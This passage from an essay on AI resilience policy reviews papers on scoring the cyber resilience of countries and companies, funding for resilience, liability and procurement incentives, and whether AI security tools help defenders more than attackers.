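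To test whether the scores predict anything, researchers would have to publish them before the next attack that strikes many countries at once, as WannaCry did, and then compare how long each country's hospitals and payment systems were down. The comparison would need to account for how many computers the attack reached in each country. Even if the scores predicted the downtime well, that result would apply only to similar harms. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control but left it out because nobody had defined it well enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it.

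Until someone has done that work, I would be wary of their suggestion that a developer might treat a model's hacking skills as a lower priority in a country that is resilient to cyberattacks. Someone in that country can use the model to attack a badly defended one.

### Scoring a company

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reverses the framework of Gandhi and colleagues, who measure a society so that companies can decide how to release AI there. It measures how a company's decisions affect the society. The paper focuses on companies that supply AI agents to others, whether or not the suppliers train the underlying models.

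The more customers such a company has, the more people depend on a product that may fail, which makes society more vulnerable. The company can add to coping capacity by giving customers tools that show failures immediately, and to adaptive capacity by restricting use in critical settings or publishing what went wrong. Simons and colleagues try the method on Microsoft's public documents. These can show what the company has promised and which features it offers, but a monitoring tool doesn't make customers better prepared unless they use it.

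The paper also contains a tension found throughout the subject. Simons and colleagues favour resilience for complicated problems because it does not depend on listing every possible failure. But when they design indicators, they say resilience is always resilience *to* a particular threat, and they have to choose one. Both statements seem right to me. People can build spare capacity without knowing what they will use it for, but they can't measure whether it is enough until they specify a threat.

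### Why so little has been built

Governments have plenty of advice. In March, RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) argued that resilience should be the central goal of AI policy and that waiting to see what happened had left institutions no stronger. In November, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration after roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and security. Carnegie's paper and the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, which is addressed to Burnham's government, followed in December. Pendleton and colleagues stress that their remedies should be adopted now, because operators will find it very expensive to change course once AI is built into their systems. American utilities began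 connecting their equipment to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

Funding has come much more slowly. Bengio and colleagues list commitments of 50 million dollars from OpenAI, 10 million from Anthropic, 2 million from a joint Microsoft and OpenAI fund, and up to 4 million pounds from the AI Security Institute. These total roughly 67 million dollars, part of which is for related subjects such as AI's effects on the economy. Private investment in generative AI was 33.9 billion dollars in 2024 alone, about 500 times as much.

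The OpenAI Foundation has made a far larger pledge, committing 25 billion dollars to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). Bengio and colleagues say the same sum will be split among several causes, one of which is technical work on AI resilience. If all of it went to resilience, it would equal 5 per cent of the 500 billion dollars pledged over four years to Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centres. No one can calculate the actual percentage until the foundation shows how it divides the money.

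Resilience is underfunded partly because its benefits are spread across many organizations. Suppose repairing a piece of free software costs 10 million dollars and saves each of 1,000 companies 50,000 dollars. Together they would save 50 million dollars, but none would pay for the repair alone. RAND makes a similar point about spare workers, who look like waste to an employer until they are needed.

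AI developers have the money, but they bear only some of the cost when their products do harm. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. Governments could change this by making developers liable or requiring insurance, or could reward resilience through tax credits and guaranteed purchases. Governments are also large customers, and Raieste and colleagues want them to write strict security requirements into their contracts, so that suppliers have to meet the requirements and can then sell the safer product to everyone. Two of the paper's ten authors work for Nortal, a company that sells digital services to governments, but the argument doesn't depend on who the supplier is.

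Simons and colleagues mention the suspicion that talk of resilience excuses companies from responsibility by treating AI as inevitable and leaving everyone else to adjust. The objection is fair when a developer pays for courses on spotting fake videos while opposing rules on making them. It is weaker against resilience in general, because liability and insurance would make developers pay for much of the adjustment.

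Even a government willing to pay for resilience might build it badly. Kapoor and Narayanan blame decades in which the United States has added procedures and given more people the power to block decisions. Building resilience would require Congress to pass laws and provide money, and agencies to work together and send warnings to thousands of schools, hospitals and small utilities. But a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with a single order, and voters may enjoy seeing the companies that created the risk bear the burden. Kapoor and Narayanan think this makes restrictions tempting even where resilience would work better.

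Governments also tend to pay attention after the damage is done. According to The Week, the commentator Tom Ough thought it took the attack on the pensions ministry and the AI Security Institute's letter to make Burnham take AI seriously. Burnham had been in office for only about four months, so he learned faster than most governments do.

### Defences that attackers can also use

Spending more on defence could make things worse if the defences are AI tools. Software that finds flaws in a hospital's network so that engineers can fix them will find the same flaws for a criminal. Bengio and colleagues accept this and add that research meant to improve defences may speed up attacks. They cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

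The usual reply is that defenders benefit more than attackers from the same tool, as happened with earlier bug-finding software. Governments can add to that advantage by arranging early, discounted access to new models for defenders. In 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit an unknown flaw. AI can also remove whole classes of flaws by translating old programs into safer programming languages. The US research agency DARPA is funding a project to do this.

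Raieste and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the defenders' advantage is general. An attacker needs only one way in and loses almost nothing by failing, while a defender who wrongly blocks a connection may cut off a hospital. Defenders also have to obey the law and explain what they did. But Raieste and colleagues think the imbalance varies greatly between systems, depending on how quickly each system's owner can fix flaws. Suppose attackers and defenders find the same 100 flaws. If the maker of a web browser fixes 95 of them within a week, attackers have five left. If a hospital can update its scanners only once a year, attackers can use all 100 for most of that year.

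The reply is strong for browsers and modern cloud services, much weaker for medical devices and factory controls, and weakest in biology, because nobody can patch the human body. For systems that are slow to repair, governments would do better to start with measures that attackers can't use themselves, such as offline backups, networks divided into sections, and staff who can work without the computer.
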